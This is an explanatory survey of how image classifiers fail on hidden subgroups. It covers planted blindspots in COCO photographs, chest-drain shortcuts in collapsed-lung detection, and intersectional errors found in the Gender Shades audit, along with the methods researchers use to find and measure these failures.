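Photographs don't come with complete lists of their features, as SpotCheck's drawings do. To see whether their results would hold for photographs, Plumb and colleagues repeated the planting experiments with COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Each network had to decide whether a photograph showed one broad type of object: an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture.

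Plumb and colleagues again planted the blindspots by mislabelling training photographs, for example by labelling every photograph of a zebra "no animal". "Zebras" is one of the less specific blindspots, which involve only one kind of object. More specific ones, such as "elephants with people", add a second object that isn't part of the network's task. To keep the groups from overlapping, they left out photographs that showed two kinds of animal (or two kinds of vehicle or furniture).

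### The same failure under different labels

Suppose an animal detector's test set has 1,000 photographs of animals, 60 of which show zebras. The detector finds 893 of the other 940 animals (95%) but only 6 of the zebras (10%). Its overall recall for "animal" is still 90%, but the zebras are a blindspot because its recall on them is 85 points lower than on the rest of the class.

Suppose a second program only has to detect zebras, and it misses the same 54 photographs. Its recall for "zebra" is 10%, which anyone who tests it will see at once. The mistakes are the same, but this is a class error, because the group that fails is now a whole class. Deep caries also went from a blindspot to a class error when it had its own label. A developer who knows about a blindspot can therefore monitor it by giving the group a label and reporting its score separately.

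Whether "elephants with people" counts as a blindspot depends less on the choice of labels. It is a blindspot for an animal detector, and for an elephant detector that reliably finds elephants when no people are present. It would become a class error only if someone defined a class for elephants with people, which few designers would do.

### Groups defined by what is missing

Some of the planted groups required the second object to be absent, as in "bicycles without a backpack". Such a group is coherent, since anyone can check a photograph for a bicycle and a backpack, but it would be hard to recognise from examples. If one photograph showed a bicycle in a hallway and another showed one in a race, few people would notice that neither contains a backpack.

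Plumb and colleagues included the absence of an object because networks sometimes rely on one object to detect another that often appears with it. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) trained a network to recognise objects in COCO. People appear in 99% of the training photographs with tennis rackets, compared with 54% of all photographs. The network detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people, but only 41.2% in pictures without them.

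That gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on the people, since rackets without players might also be smaller or partly hidden in a bag. So the researchers took photographs with both and covered only the people. The network's prediction changed 63% of the time. Covering people creates an unnatural picture, which might itself change the prediction, but the gap in ordinary photographs also suggests that the network relied on the people.

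They ran this test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which covering the second object changed the answer at least 40% of the time. One pair was toothbrushes and people. People are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in others, so counting which objects occur together would have missed this pair. By contrast, in a separate experiment with 13 pairs, five showed little or no loss of accuracy even when the two objects almost always appeared together in training.

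The presence of another object can also cause errors. Covering a cat often changed the network's answer about whether the picture contained a tie. In COCO, "ties with cats" falls within "ties without people", which is also a blindspot, so comparing scores can't show whether the cat or the missing person causes the errors, but covering the cat can.

More recent models also depend on context. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) used COCO photographs to test 18 vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Half of its 2,000 questions were about objects that were present but unlikely in the scene, and half were about absent objects that would have fitted in. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, missed 29% of the unlikely objects and wrongly reported 11% of the absent ones as present. Small objects are harder to see, but size doesn't explain the whole result. Among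 large objects, GPT-5 found 84% of the unlikely ones, compared with 94% of large objects in an older test that did not select for unlikely settings.

Li and colleagues then trained one of the other models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 600 questions of this kind. The training mostly helped it avoid reporting objects that weren't there. Its accuracy on absent objects rose from 85% to 90%, but the share of unlikely objects it found rose only from 75% to 76%.

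### Which blindspots took hold

Mislabelling a whole group had produced a blindspot every time with drawings, but it often failed to with photographs. Plumb and colleagues counted a planted blindspot as successful if the network's recall was at least 20 points lower on the group than outside it. They tried 90 configurations, 30 each with one, two and three blindspots, and discarded any in which an intended blindspot failed to appear.

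Plumb and colleagues successfully planted all the intended blindspots in 65 configurations: 26 with one blindspot, 20 with two and 19 with three. Chance alone would explain most of this decline. If each blindspot had an independent 87% chance of success, all three would succeed about 65% of the time, close to the observed 63%.

Specificity made a clearer difference. Of COCO's 24 kinds of animal, vehicle and furniture, 22 became blindspots when the researchers mislabelled the whole kind. They then built 60 two-object blindspots from those 22, and the networks failed to learn 12 of them. This may be because it is easier for a network to learn that elephants count as "no animal" than to learn to treat elephants differently when people are nearby, especially if the people are small and in the background.

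These failures complicated the comparison of search methods. Blindspots with two objects made up 54% of those successfully planted in networks with one blindspot, but only 40% in networks with three. Comparing the two kinds of network directly would have mixed the effect of having more blindspots with the effect of having less specific ones. Plumb and colleagues therefore made two more sets of networks, one with only single-object blindspots and one with a single blindspot per network.

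### A gap that comes from a narrower group

A group can pass the 20-point test even if the network does badly on only part of it. Suppose the test set has 200 photographs of elephants with people, and in 60 of them someone is riding the elephant. The network finds 6 of the 60 elephants with riders (10%) and 126 of the other 140 (90%), so its recall for the whole group is 66%. If it finds 90% of all other animals, the gap is 24 points and "elephants with people" passes. But a person standing beside an elephant doesn't lower recall, so a developer who collected more photographs of elephants with bystanders would be wasting effort.

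You could not see this from COCO's labels, which cover elephants and people but not riding. Plumb and colleagues warn that any gap they measured may really come from a narrower group that has no label. The tench that nobody was holding were a natural example, since most of the drop came from those under water.

Konforti and colleagues found another in Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Researchers usually treat "landbirds on water" as one failing group, because most landbirds in the training images have land behind them. Yet the network in this study classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly. One cluster of its errors contained landbirds that it had also misclassified as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, and nearly all of them are when the background is a lake. Water alone usually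 didn't cause an error, but the wrong size combined with the lake apparently did. This explains the errors better than it defines a new blindspot, because a person can't yet tell from a new picture whether the network will classify a landbird as medium-sized.

The 20-point test can also hide a failure that is broader than intended. If mislabelling elephants with people taught the network to miss all elephants, "elephants with people" would still pass, because the test compares it with every other animal. Comparing it with elephants without people would reveal the broader failure.

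### Searching the photographs

The four search methods found far fewer blindspots in photographs than in drawings, even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed the scoring. Only half of a candidate group had to lie inside a planted blindspot, and the matching candidates had to cover only half of that blindspot, instead of 80% in both cases. PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell from 0.88 to 0.48, Domino's from 0.64 to 0.38, Spotlight's from 0.79 to 0.14, and Barlow's from 0.43 to 0.09.

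The main patterns from the drawings carried over. In the two further sets of networks, the methods generally did worse when a network had more blindspots, and all of them did worse on two-object blindspots than on single-object ones. Domino beat PlaneSpot when a network had only one single-object blindspot, but PlaneSpot did better when there were several.

Discovery rates were higher in a smaller experiment with OpenImages, another large collection of photographs. The networks separated birds from other animals, and each planted blindspot was one kind of bird, such as chickens. The rates ranged from 0.39 for Barlow to 0.61 for PlaneSpot. But all the blindspots were of the less specific kind, and the candidates had to cover only 30% of each one.

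None of these figures comes with a false discovery rate, because a candidate group that matches no planted blindspot may be a natural one. A method can therefore return any number of worthless groups without lowering its score. Natural blindspots may also lower the discovery rate by taking places in a method's list that planted ones would otherwise fill.

Plumb and colleagues suggest checking an unmatched group by writing a description of it, collecting new photographs that fit the description, and measuring the network's accuracy on them. This takes far more work than comparing two lists of images. Johnson and colleagues later ran a study of this kind with human participants.

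### From whole photographs to single objects

A photograph labelled "bicycle" and "person" might show a cyclist, or a parked bicycle with a pedestrian across the street. If a network misses bicycles that have someone in front of them, these labels can't describe the problem. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores individual objects instead of whole photographs. It studies detectors and segmentation networks (which trace the outlines of objects). Each subgroup contains all the objects or wrongly reported regions that match a sentence, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

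A language model proposes some of the sentences from a description of the task, and the method derives others from captions of regions in the data. A vision-language model then judges whether each region matches each sentence. The answer is not a plain yes or no but a score between 0 and 1:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no measure how strongly the model favours each answer.

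To check a sentence, Zhang and colleagues test whether errors become more common as image regions match it more closely. If being hidden behind a person makes bicycles hard to detect, the clearest examples should have the most errors. The method takes the regions that score above 0.5, sorts them by score, and fits a straight line to the errors in successive stretches of the list. It accepts the sentence if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in score.

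This differs from the usual definition of a blindspot. If a detector missed 90% of all the matching bicycles, clear and borderline alike, the line would be flat and the method would reject the sentence despite the large gap. Using the steepest line makes acceptance more likely, because a stretch may contain as few as five regions, and a couple of chance errors can tilt a line through so few points. Requiring a strong and statistically significant correlation between score and error instead gave almost the same F1 score (0.78 rather than 0.77), so chance tilts were probably not a major problem in this experiment.

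To build their test data, Zhang and colleagues ran four detectors and a segmentation network on more than 12,000 images from COCO and two other collections. Three researchers studied the errors and described 21 failing groups for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these groups. Zhang and colleagues then replaced all errors outside the groups with correct answers. This makes it possible to count false discoveries, because every failure left in the edited results belongs to a described group. It also makes the search easier than on a detector's real output.

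GH-ESD returned 102 sentences for the detectors. A language model judged that 74% of them matched one of the described groups, and that together they covered 90% of the groups. HiBug2, an earlier method that combines tags such as size and lighting, returned 3,666 combinations, of which 36% matched. The same language model had helped write GH-ESD's sentences, which may have biased its judgement in their favour. The difference was smaller in a comparison based on the human annotations. On average, 73% of the ten regions that best fitted GH-ESD's closest sentence belonged to the described group, compared with 63% for HiBug2.

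| Described group | Closest sentence from GH-ESD | Share of top ten in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Dumpsters mistaken for trucks | Dumpsters or large bins that look like a truck | 100% |
| Missed bicycles, seen from the front or back, that someone is riding or pushing | Bicycle partially occluded by a person | 80% |
| Missed vases without flowers or plants | Vase with no flower or plants inside | 50% |
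| Strollers mistaken for bicycles | Folding bicycle | 20% |
| Missed surfboards on land (segmentation) | None | 0% |

The vases and surfboards, like the tennis rackets without players, are missing their usual companion or setting. The method also rejected some plausible sentences. Errors on "very distant cars" did not rise consistently with the strength of the match, and there were too few cars hidden behind trees to decide.

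Scoring single objects also makes a failure easier to measure. A detector may miss one half-hidden face in a photograph of a crowd and find twenty others, so its score on the whole photograph is a poor measure of how well it detects hidden faces. When Zhang and colleagues tested the sentence "faces partially hidden by objects", 60% of the top ten results were correct for whole images, compared with 80% for individual faces.

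Finally, they used the bicycle sentence to repair a detector. Further training on COCO's bicycle photographs raised its average precision on bicycles (a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 100) from 27.2 to 28.6. Training that gave extra weight to errors associated with partly hidden bicycles raised it to 33.6. But the weighted training also changed the network in larger steps, using a learning rate five times as high, so the description of the blindspot may not account for the whole improvement.

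## Collapsed lungs without a chest drain: a blindspot hidden inside a diagnosis

Blindspots also arise without anyone planting them. In one of the best-known examples, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that a network for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the usual treatment for the condition (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*).

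A lung collapses, partly or completely, when air gets between it and the chest wall. Doctors call this a pneumothorax. The main sign on an X-ray is the edge of the lung, a thin and sometimes very faint line that has come away from the ribs. Doctors may just monitor a small collapse, but they often put a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain is usually much easier to see on an X-ray than the edge of the lung.

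A chest drain shows that somebody has already diagnosed the collapsed lung; it is not a sign of the disease itself. But drains are far more common in patients with a collapsed lung than in other patients, so a network can classify many images correctly by detecting the drain.

### What the radiologist noticed

The network was a copy of CheXNet, a well-known classifier for chest X-rays. It was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The collection has labels for 14 conditions but none for drains. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled the test images for drains so the team could score the network separately on cases with and without them.

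They used the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The network gives each X-ray a score for how confident it is that the X-ray shows a collapse, and its users choose the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes". A lower threshold finds more collapses but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of collapses found against the share of other X-rays wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapse gets a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

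The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapses with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the network reported a collapse, it was right 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for patients without one. Part of this difference in precision would appear even if the network were equally good on both groups, because patients with a drain are much more likely to have a collapse.

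### How the majority sets the score

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a drain in 80% of the test X-rays that showed a collapse. If researchers compare both groups of collapses with the same X-rays of other patients, the overall AUC is an average weighted by the size of each group:

AUC = s × AUC(drain) + (1 − s) × AUC(no drain),

where s is the share of collapses with a drain. At 80%, the patients without drains count for only a fifth of the score. Even if the network could do no better than guess on them, its overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85, which still looks respectable.

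The published numbers don't quite fit this formula, which gives an overall AUC of 0.91 instead of 0.87. The team may have compared each group with a different set of X-rays from other patients. Or drains may have been less common than 80%, since a share of 59% would give 0.87. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used drain labels for 3,543 other collapses from the NIH collection, in which only 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women had a drain. They note the conflict with the earlier figure and advise caution because non-experts supplied some of the labels. The share of patients with drains is therefore uncertain, but the AUC gap between patients with and without drains doesn't depend on it.

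Diagnosis matters most for patients without drains, because a collapsed lung can be life-threatening if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, found that X-rays showing a collapse at a Munich hospital waited an average of an hour and a half for a radiologist's report, although an X-ray takes only a minute or two to read. A program that moved likely collapses to the front of the queue could save much of that time. But if it relied on drains, it would mostly bring forward patients whom doctors had already treated.

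### Four conditions behind hidden subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for failures on unlabelled subgroups of a class. They expected it when the subgroup is rare, its labels are often wrong, its visible signs are subtle, or the class is spuriously correlated with something the subgroup lacks, as collapsed lungs are with chest drains.

They studied rarity and subtlety using a network that detects hip fractures. Its recall was 98.1% on all 643 fractures. This fell to 90.0% on the 38 that a radiologist described as subtle and 91.1% on the 81 "cervical" fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Both gaps are smaller than the 10 percentage points that several definitions of a blindspot require. Yet the network missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general, and about seven of its 12 misses were cervical fractures.

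Rarity alone doesn't explain the hip results. Subtrochanteric fractures, which lie lower on the bone, were even rarer than cervical ones, with only 29 cases, but the network found 95.7% of them.

Another example comes from MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A network trained on these labels had an overall AUC of 0.91. It scored 0.98 on images with metal hardware, such as screws and plates, but 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease, even though hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal cases and joint disease in 43%. Worn joints are often harder to see than metal. Their labels were also less accurate. Only 60% of the images in which a radiologist saw joint degeneration had the label "abnormal", compared with 85% of those with hardware. This may be because radiologists tend to leave unimportant findings out of their reports. Oakden-Rayner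 and colleagues doubt that this failure would harm patients, since degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

Eyuboglu and colleagues drew on this work when they chose the three types of failing group for their tests of Domino. Their rare, correlated and mislabelled groups match three of the four conditions. They have no type for subtle signs, probably because researchers can create the other three by selecting or relabelling training images but can't make a fracture fainter that way. Some subtle fractures may also be too faint for any radiologist to find, and Metzen and colleagues' formula would exclude those errors.

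### Three ways to look

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the hip and MURA results by labelling subtypes in advance, which they call schema completion. This gives a reliable score for every subtype on the list, and a professional body could agree on the list before anyone builds a network. But the method is slow, and it misses subtypes that nobody thought to include. A new treatment can also make the list out of date by leaving marks on the images that experts had not seen when they wrote it.

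They found the drain problem by reviewing the network's errors. With this method, a reviewer only needs to label the groups that look suspicious, but has to notice them first and may well miss a failure that is rare but dangerous. A missing object is easy to overlook, so it probably helped here that radiologists expect to see a drain in many X-rays of collapsed lungs.

The third approach is to let a program group the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues divided the network's representations of the test X-rays with a collapsed lung into two to five clusters, then compared clusters with very different error rates. A drain was visible in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On MURA, the same procedure failed to separate the joint disease, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other. The drain result was also only a test of whether clustering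 could recover a group the team already knew about.

Olesen and colleagues used clustering to find something new. They studied networks that detect pneumothorax and atelectasis, a condition in which part of the lung fails to inflate. Their method recovered the known problem with drains. For atelectasis, they looked through the best and worst clusters and suspected that the difference lay in the cables of heart monitors. To check, they labelled 100 X-rays from each cluster:

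| Patients | Cables in the worst cluster | Cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

Among patients with cables, the network did well on those who had atelectasis and badly on those who didn't, as one would expect if it treated the cables as a sign of the disease. The team had to label only 400 images to find this, but a person still had to look at the clusters and guess what mattered.

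### Is the drain really the cause?

The network's lower score on patients without drains suggests that it relies on the drains, but those patients could instead be harder cases, since doctors may leave small collapses to heal by themselves. Smaller collapses are harder to detect. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, a program detected 97.4% of collapses larger than 35 millimetres but only 44.9% of smaller ones.

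In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the original measurement with networks trained on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford. They took 300 collapses with drains and 300 without, and compared each group with 300 X-rays that showed neither a collapse nor a drain. The AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. On NIH X-rays, the same networks scored 0.81 and 0.66. Using six times as many training images raised all the scores but narrowed the gaps by only about 2 points. The gap therefore isn't peculiar to one network or hospital, but the results would look much the same if the collapses without drains were smaller.

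Among 677 patients with a collapsed lung on one side, Rueckel and colleagues found that those without a drain did not have smaller collapses. The gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 centimetre in 41% of patients without a drain and 40% of those with one. It was over 2 centimetres in 32% of patients without a drain and 28% of those with one. Even so, an early version of the team's program had an AUC of 0.60 for patients without drains and 0.77 for those with them.

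They also varied which patients without a collapse they used for comparison. The early version could not distinguish patients who had a collapse but no drain from patients who had a drain but no collapse, whatever the size of the collapse. When the patients with a collapse had drains and the others didn't, its AUC rose as high as 0.86. If size were the whole explanation, drains in the comparison group should have made little difference. Patients with drains may also be sicker and harder to X-ray well, but that wouldn't explain why the classifier does better when the patients with a collapse have the drains.

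Another way to control for difficulty is to give networks a task in which a drain doesn't help. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained networks on the smallest quarter of collapses in a set of 2,379. When the team trained only a simple final layer on top, the best networks found more than 95% of the small collapses with a drain, but no network did better than chance on those without one. Retraining the whole network raised the best recall without drains to 72%.

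The same team also had networks trace the outline of each small collapse, which requires finding the edge of the lung, so knowing that there is a drain helps little. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct outline, the best network scored 0.31 on collapses without drains and 0.25 on those with them. Both scores are poor, but they don't suggest that the collapses without drains were harder to see. Drains were slightly more common among the smallest collapses in this dataset (77%) than among the largest (71%), perhaps because a working drain shrinks the collapse.

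Researchers can test the cause more directly by editing one part of an X-ray and leaving the rest alone, much as Plumb and colleagues covered the people in photographs of tennis rackets. *RadEdit* (2023) uses an image generator to remove the collapse from an X-ray while keeping the drain. Real collections seldom contain such images, and they made up only 1% of the collection used for this test. Classifiers did worse on the edited images, and even one trained to be more robust showed a small drop. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes a similar tool that can add or remove drains and pacemakers.

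### A gap between men and women

Chest drains also explain most of the difference in how well pneumothorax classifiers perform on men and women. Earlier studies had found this difference even when the training set contained equal numbers of each. Later work found no support for the suggestion that breast tissue caused it by hiding part of the lung.

Olesen and colleagues noticed that in CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women without one. A network that relies on drains will therefore raise more false alarms among men. The difference in AUC between the sexes was statistically significant with the natural mix of patients, but not when the team balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes. Differences in other illnesses may also contribute, but the team did not test this.

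Men are a coherent group, and comparing scores by sex would have shown a real gap. But collecting more X-rays of men would probably not have helped, because the new images would have contained the same link between drains and collapses. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* addresses a similar problem in breast X-rays by adjusting for overlapping features. After the adjustment, distorted tissue was still associated with missed abnormalities, but race and breast density were not.

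### Networks without the blindspot

Training can weaken the reliance on drains. Rueckel and colleagues trained the final version of their program on X-rays in which people had outlined every collapse. Its AUC was 0.83 without drains and 0.89 with them, so the gap had fallen from 17 points to 6. For collapses larger than 1 centimetre, the effect of a drain was no longer statistically significant. The final version also used data from more hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

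Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, reported that a system performed similarly on x-rays with and without chest drains. The system first locates the lungs, then examines the patches most likely to show a collapse.

Another approach is to train the network to recognise drains as a separate finding. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial program trained to report 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for ordinary collapses was 0.981, and it did no worse on patients without drains by the study's standard, which allowed a drop of up to 0.05.

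The largest drop was for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup in the study that the program had not learned to label. The team sees this as circumstantial evidence that labelling subgroups helps, though collapses are also harder to see in patients who are lying down. The test X-rays came from the same sources as the training data, and only 65 of the ordinary collapses had no drain. The team also compared each subgroup with the whole test set, which makes any gap look somewhat smaller than it is.

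### When nobody has recorded the subgroup

Researchers still use the drain problem to test new methods. The big collections still lack drain labels, so researchers often use a network to generate them. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used a drain detector that was 97.1% accurate on its test images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a weaker one, with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, and kept only the X-rays with the most confident predictions.

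Mistakes in such labels put some images in the wrong subgroup. Suppose a classifier misses 50% of collapsed lungs without a drain and 10% of those with one, and the groups are equally large. If a random fifth of the drain labels are wrong, the measured miss rates will be 42% and 18%, a gap of 24 points instead of 40.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, try to reduce this problem with a method called CAPRA. It estimates attributes such as age group, sex and image quality from the image itself, then corrects the estimates using a small set of images for which the true values are known. The corrected probability that an image belongs to a group is

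q = (1 − λ) × p + λ × C,

where p is the original estimate, C is how often images with the same best guess really belonged to that group, and λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. If the network is 90% sure that a patient is over 60, but only 70% of such guesses were right on the known images, a λ of 0.5 gives a probability of 80%.

CAPRA found the largest accuracy gaps between age groups in retinal photographs and between body parts in skin photographs. It was less reliable on chest X-rays, where its groups matched the recorded direction of the X-ray beam in only 70.5% of cases. The gap between its groups was 22.5 points, compared with 6.3 between the true groups. Wrong group labels can evidently exaggerate a gap as well as hide it, perhaps because images that are hard to sort are also hard to diagnose.

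The chest X-ray test covered sex, age and the position the X-ray was taken from, but not chest drains. CAPRA could include drains if someone added them to the list and labelled some examples. But it fills in missing records only for attributes people have already thought of, which is also the main weakness of labelling subtypes in advance.

Liu and colleagues use radiologists' written reports, which often mention things that no label covers. Their method extends Domino by clustering X-rays together with their reports and technical records. It then looks for words that distinguish the failures. For each word t, it calculates

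DS(t) = μ_err(t) − μ_ref(t),

where μ_err(t) measures how prominent the word is in the reports of a failing group, and μ_ref(t) does the same for correctly classified images of the same class.

The test used pneumothorax classifiers trained on data in which tubes and other devices mostly appeared in patients *without* a collapse, the reverse of the usual pattern. "Tube" and "line" were consistently among the words that stood out in the reports. The reports were more useful for describing the failing group than for finding it. Of the ten X-rays that best fitted the most accurate candidate group, 57% on average belonged to the planted group, with or without the reports. Adding only the technical records to the images raised this to 64%.

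A distinctive word can also need interpretation. In another test, the classifier did badly on X-rays taken from the front, and the most distinctive word was "portable". Hospitals use portable machines for patients who can't leave their beds, and these machines usually take the picture from the front. Someone who didn't know this might have concluded that the portable machines caused the errors.

### A failing group that nobody can describe

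Some differences between X-rays may not appear in any report. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) groups images by their frequencies instead of their content. The Fourier transform splits an image into patterns of different fineness. Gradual changes in brightness have low frequencies, while sharp edges and grain have high ones. The average strength at each frequency gives a profile of the image, and the method groups X-rays whose profiles have similar shapes. X-rays of very different patients can have similar profiles if, for instance, the same machine took them.

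The classifier's AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, in some cases nearly twice as much. For detecting fluid around the lungs in NIH X-rays, its AUC was 0.645 on the worst group. When the team divided the same X-rays by age, sex or viewing position, its AUC never fell below 0.82 on any group. The team looked at example images and patient records but found no obvious difference that would explain the results.

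A semantic feature is one that people can name. "Has an unusual frequency profile" hardly qualifies, so a group of X-rays that share only that profile is not a blindspot in the usual sense. The group is still more informative than the set of all the classifier's errors, because a computer can tell whether a new X-ray belongs to it without knowing the diagnosis. A hospital could use it to decide which results a radiologist should double-check. But the profile alone doesn't tell a developer which patients or machines to collect more X-rays from. If someone traced the profile to blurred images or a particular scanner, people could describe the group in those terms, and it would become an ordinary blindspot.

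That may happen for some of the groups, but it is less likely for the one that scored 0.645. Halimi and colleagues pooled all the X-rays from clusters of fewer than ten images, and this pool has an identical score, so it is evidently the same group. The pooled X-rays have unusual profiles, but those profiles need not resemble one another. Unusual profiles also don't always predict failure. In a collection from Spain, the classifier did about 4 points better on the pooled X-rays than on the whole test set for two of the three conditions studied.

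## Darker-skinned women in gender classification: a blindspot where two attributes meet

The drain problem went unnoticed because the X-rays had no labels for drains. A developer can also miss a blindspot by checking the right attributes only one at a time. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face "female" or "male". It was the first study to score such programs on combinations of gender and skin type, and all three did worst on darker-skinned women.

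### The audit

The programs were online services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Customers could submit a photograph and get a label back, but the companies didn't disclose what images they had trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each tended to do better on people from their own region.

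Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women. They made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse. A classifier that got every one of them wrong could still have been over 95% accurate on the set.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations whose skin colours are towards one end of the range or the other. The portraits are an easy test because people face the camera in good light.

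A dermatologist used the photographs to grade each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from lightest to darkest. Buolamwini and Gebru called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". They labeled gender based on names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance. The set had about 271 darker women, 318 darker men, 296 lighter women and 385 lighter men.

The programs had these error rates in April and May 2017:

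| Group | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Women | 10.7% | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 22.4% | 16.5% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The error rate is the share of a group's faces that the program labelled wrongly. The paper defines it as one minus precision, but its figures are consistent only with one minus recall. The 6.0% for Face++ on lighter-skinned women is probably a mistake, since the program's other scores imply a rate between 9% and 10%.

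Microsoft's program had 19 points lower recall on darker women than on lighter women, and IBM's had 28 points lower. Darker women are therefore a blindspot for both programs if the required margin is 10 points, but only for IBM's if it is 20. With a 10-point margin, darker men are also a blindspot for IBM's program, whose recall was 12 points lower on them than on lighter men.

### What the separate scores reveal

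The separate scores for gender and skin type show that something was wrong with Microsoft's program, but the worst of them is an error rate of 12.9%, well below the 20.8% for darker women. The scores could also mislead a developer into treating the poor results on women as a class error and collecting more photographs of women. If the new photographs resembled IJB-A, lighter women would outnumber darker women by more than four to one, although the program already got 98.3% of lighter women right and did better on them than on darker men.

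A reader who knew the group sizes could have worked out that the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. Microsoft's program misclassified about 61 women but only about 5 people with lighter skin, so at least 56 of those women had darker skin. That gives an error rate of at least about 21% for darker-skinned women. For IBM, the same subtraction gives at least 34%, just below the measured 34.7%. These estimates are close because the programs made very few mistakes on lighter faces.

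In other cases the separate scores give no warning at all. Suppose a test set has 1,000 faces, 250 from each of the four groups, and a program has these accuracies:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Darker skin | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The program scores 75% on men, women, lighter faces and darker faces. Subtracting one group's errors from another's doesn't show how many darker-skinned women it misclassifies. It misclassifies 125 women and 125 people with lighter skin, but the 125 women could all have lighter skin, all have darker skin, or be a mixture. A program that got 75% right for every combination of gender and skin tone would have the same four scores as one that failed on half of the darker-skinned women and half of the lighter-skinned men and made no other errors.

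Since gender is the label in this example, a developer who compared skin types within each class would discover the problem. If the program instead detected smiles, with the same four accuracies, then within the class "smiling" accuracy would again be 75% for each gender and each skin type. The developer would see the failure only in a table that combined the two attributes. With more attributes, a failure may not appear in any table of pairs.

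Real failures seldom cancel out so neatly, but they can partly cancel. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested whether models that process text, images and sound could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 80.1% of Asian women and 91.1% of Asian men, but for 94.5% of Black women and 87.5% of Black men. Averaged over these four groups, accuracy was only 2 points lower for women than for men, because the 11-point gap against Asian women was partly offset by the 7-point gap in favor of Black women.

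### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a classifier gives a positive decision, such as a loan, only to Black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, half of each gender and half of each race get the loan, but no Black woman does. This can happen by design or by accident.

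Their solution is to check a whole family of subgroups, G. Each member g of the family is a rule that takes a person's protected attributes, such as race and gender, and returns 1 if the person belongs to the subgroup and 0 otherwise. A classifier passes if every g in the family satisfies

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ.

For missed cases, α is the share of all people who belong to both the subgroup and the class. β is the difference between the miss rate for those people and the miss rate for the whole class, and γ is the largest value allowed for α × β.

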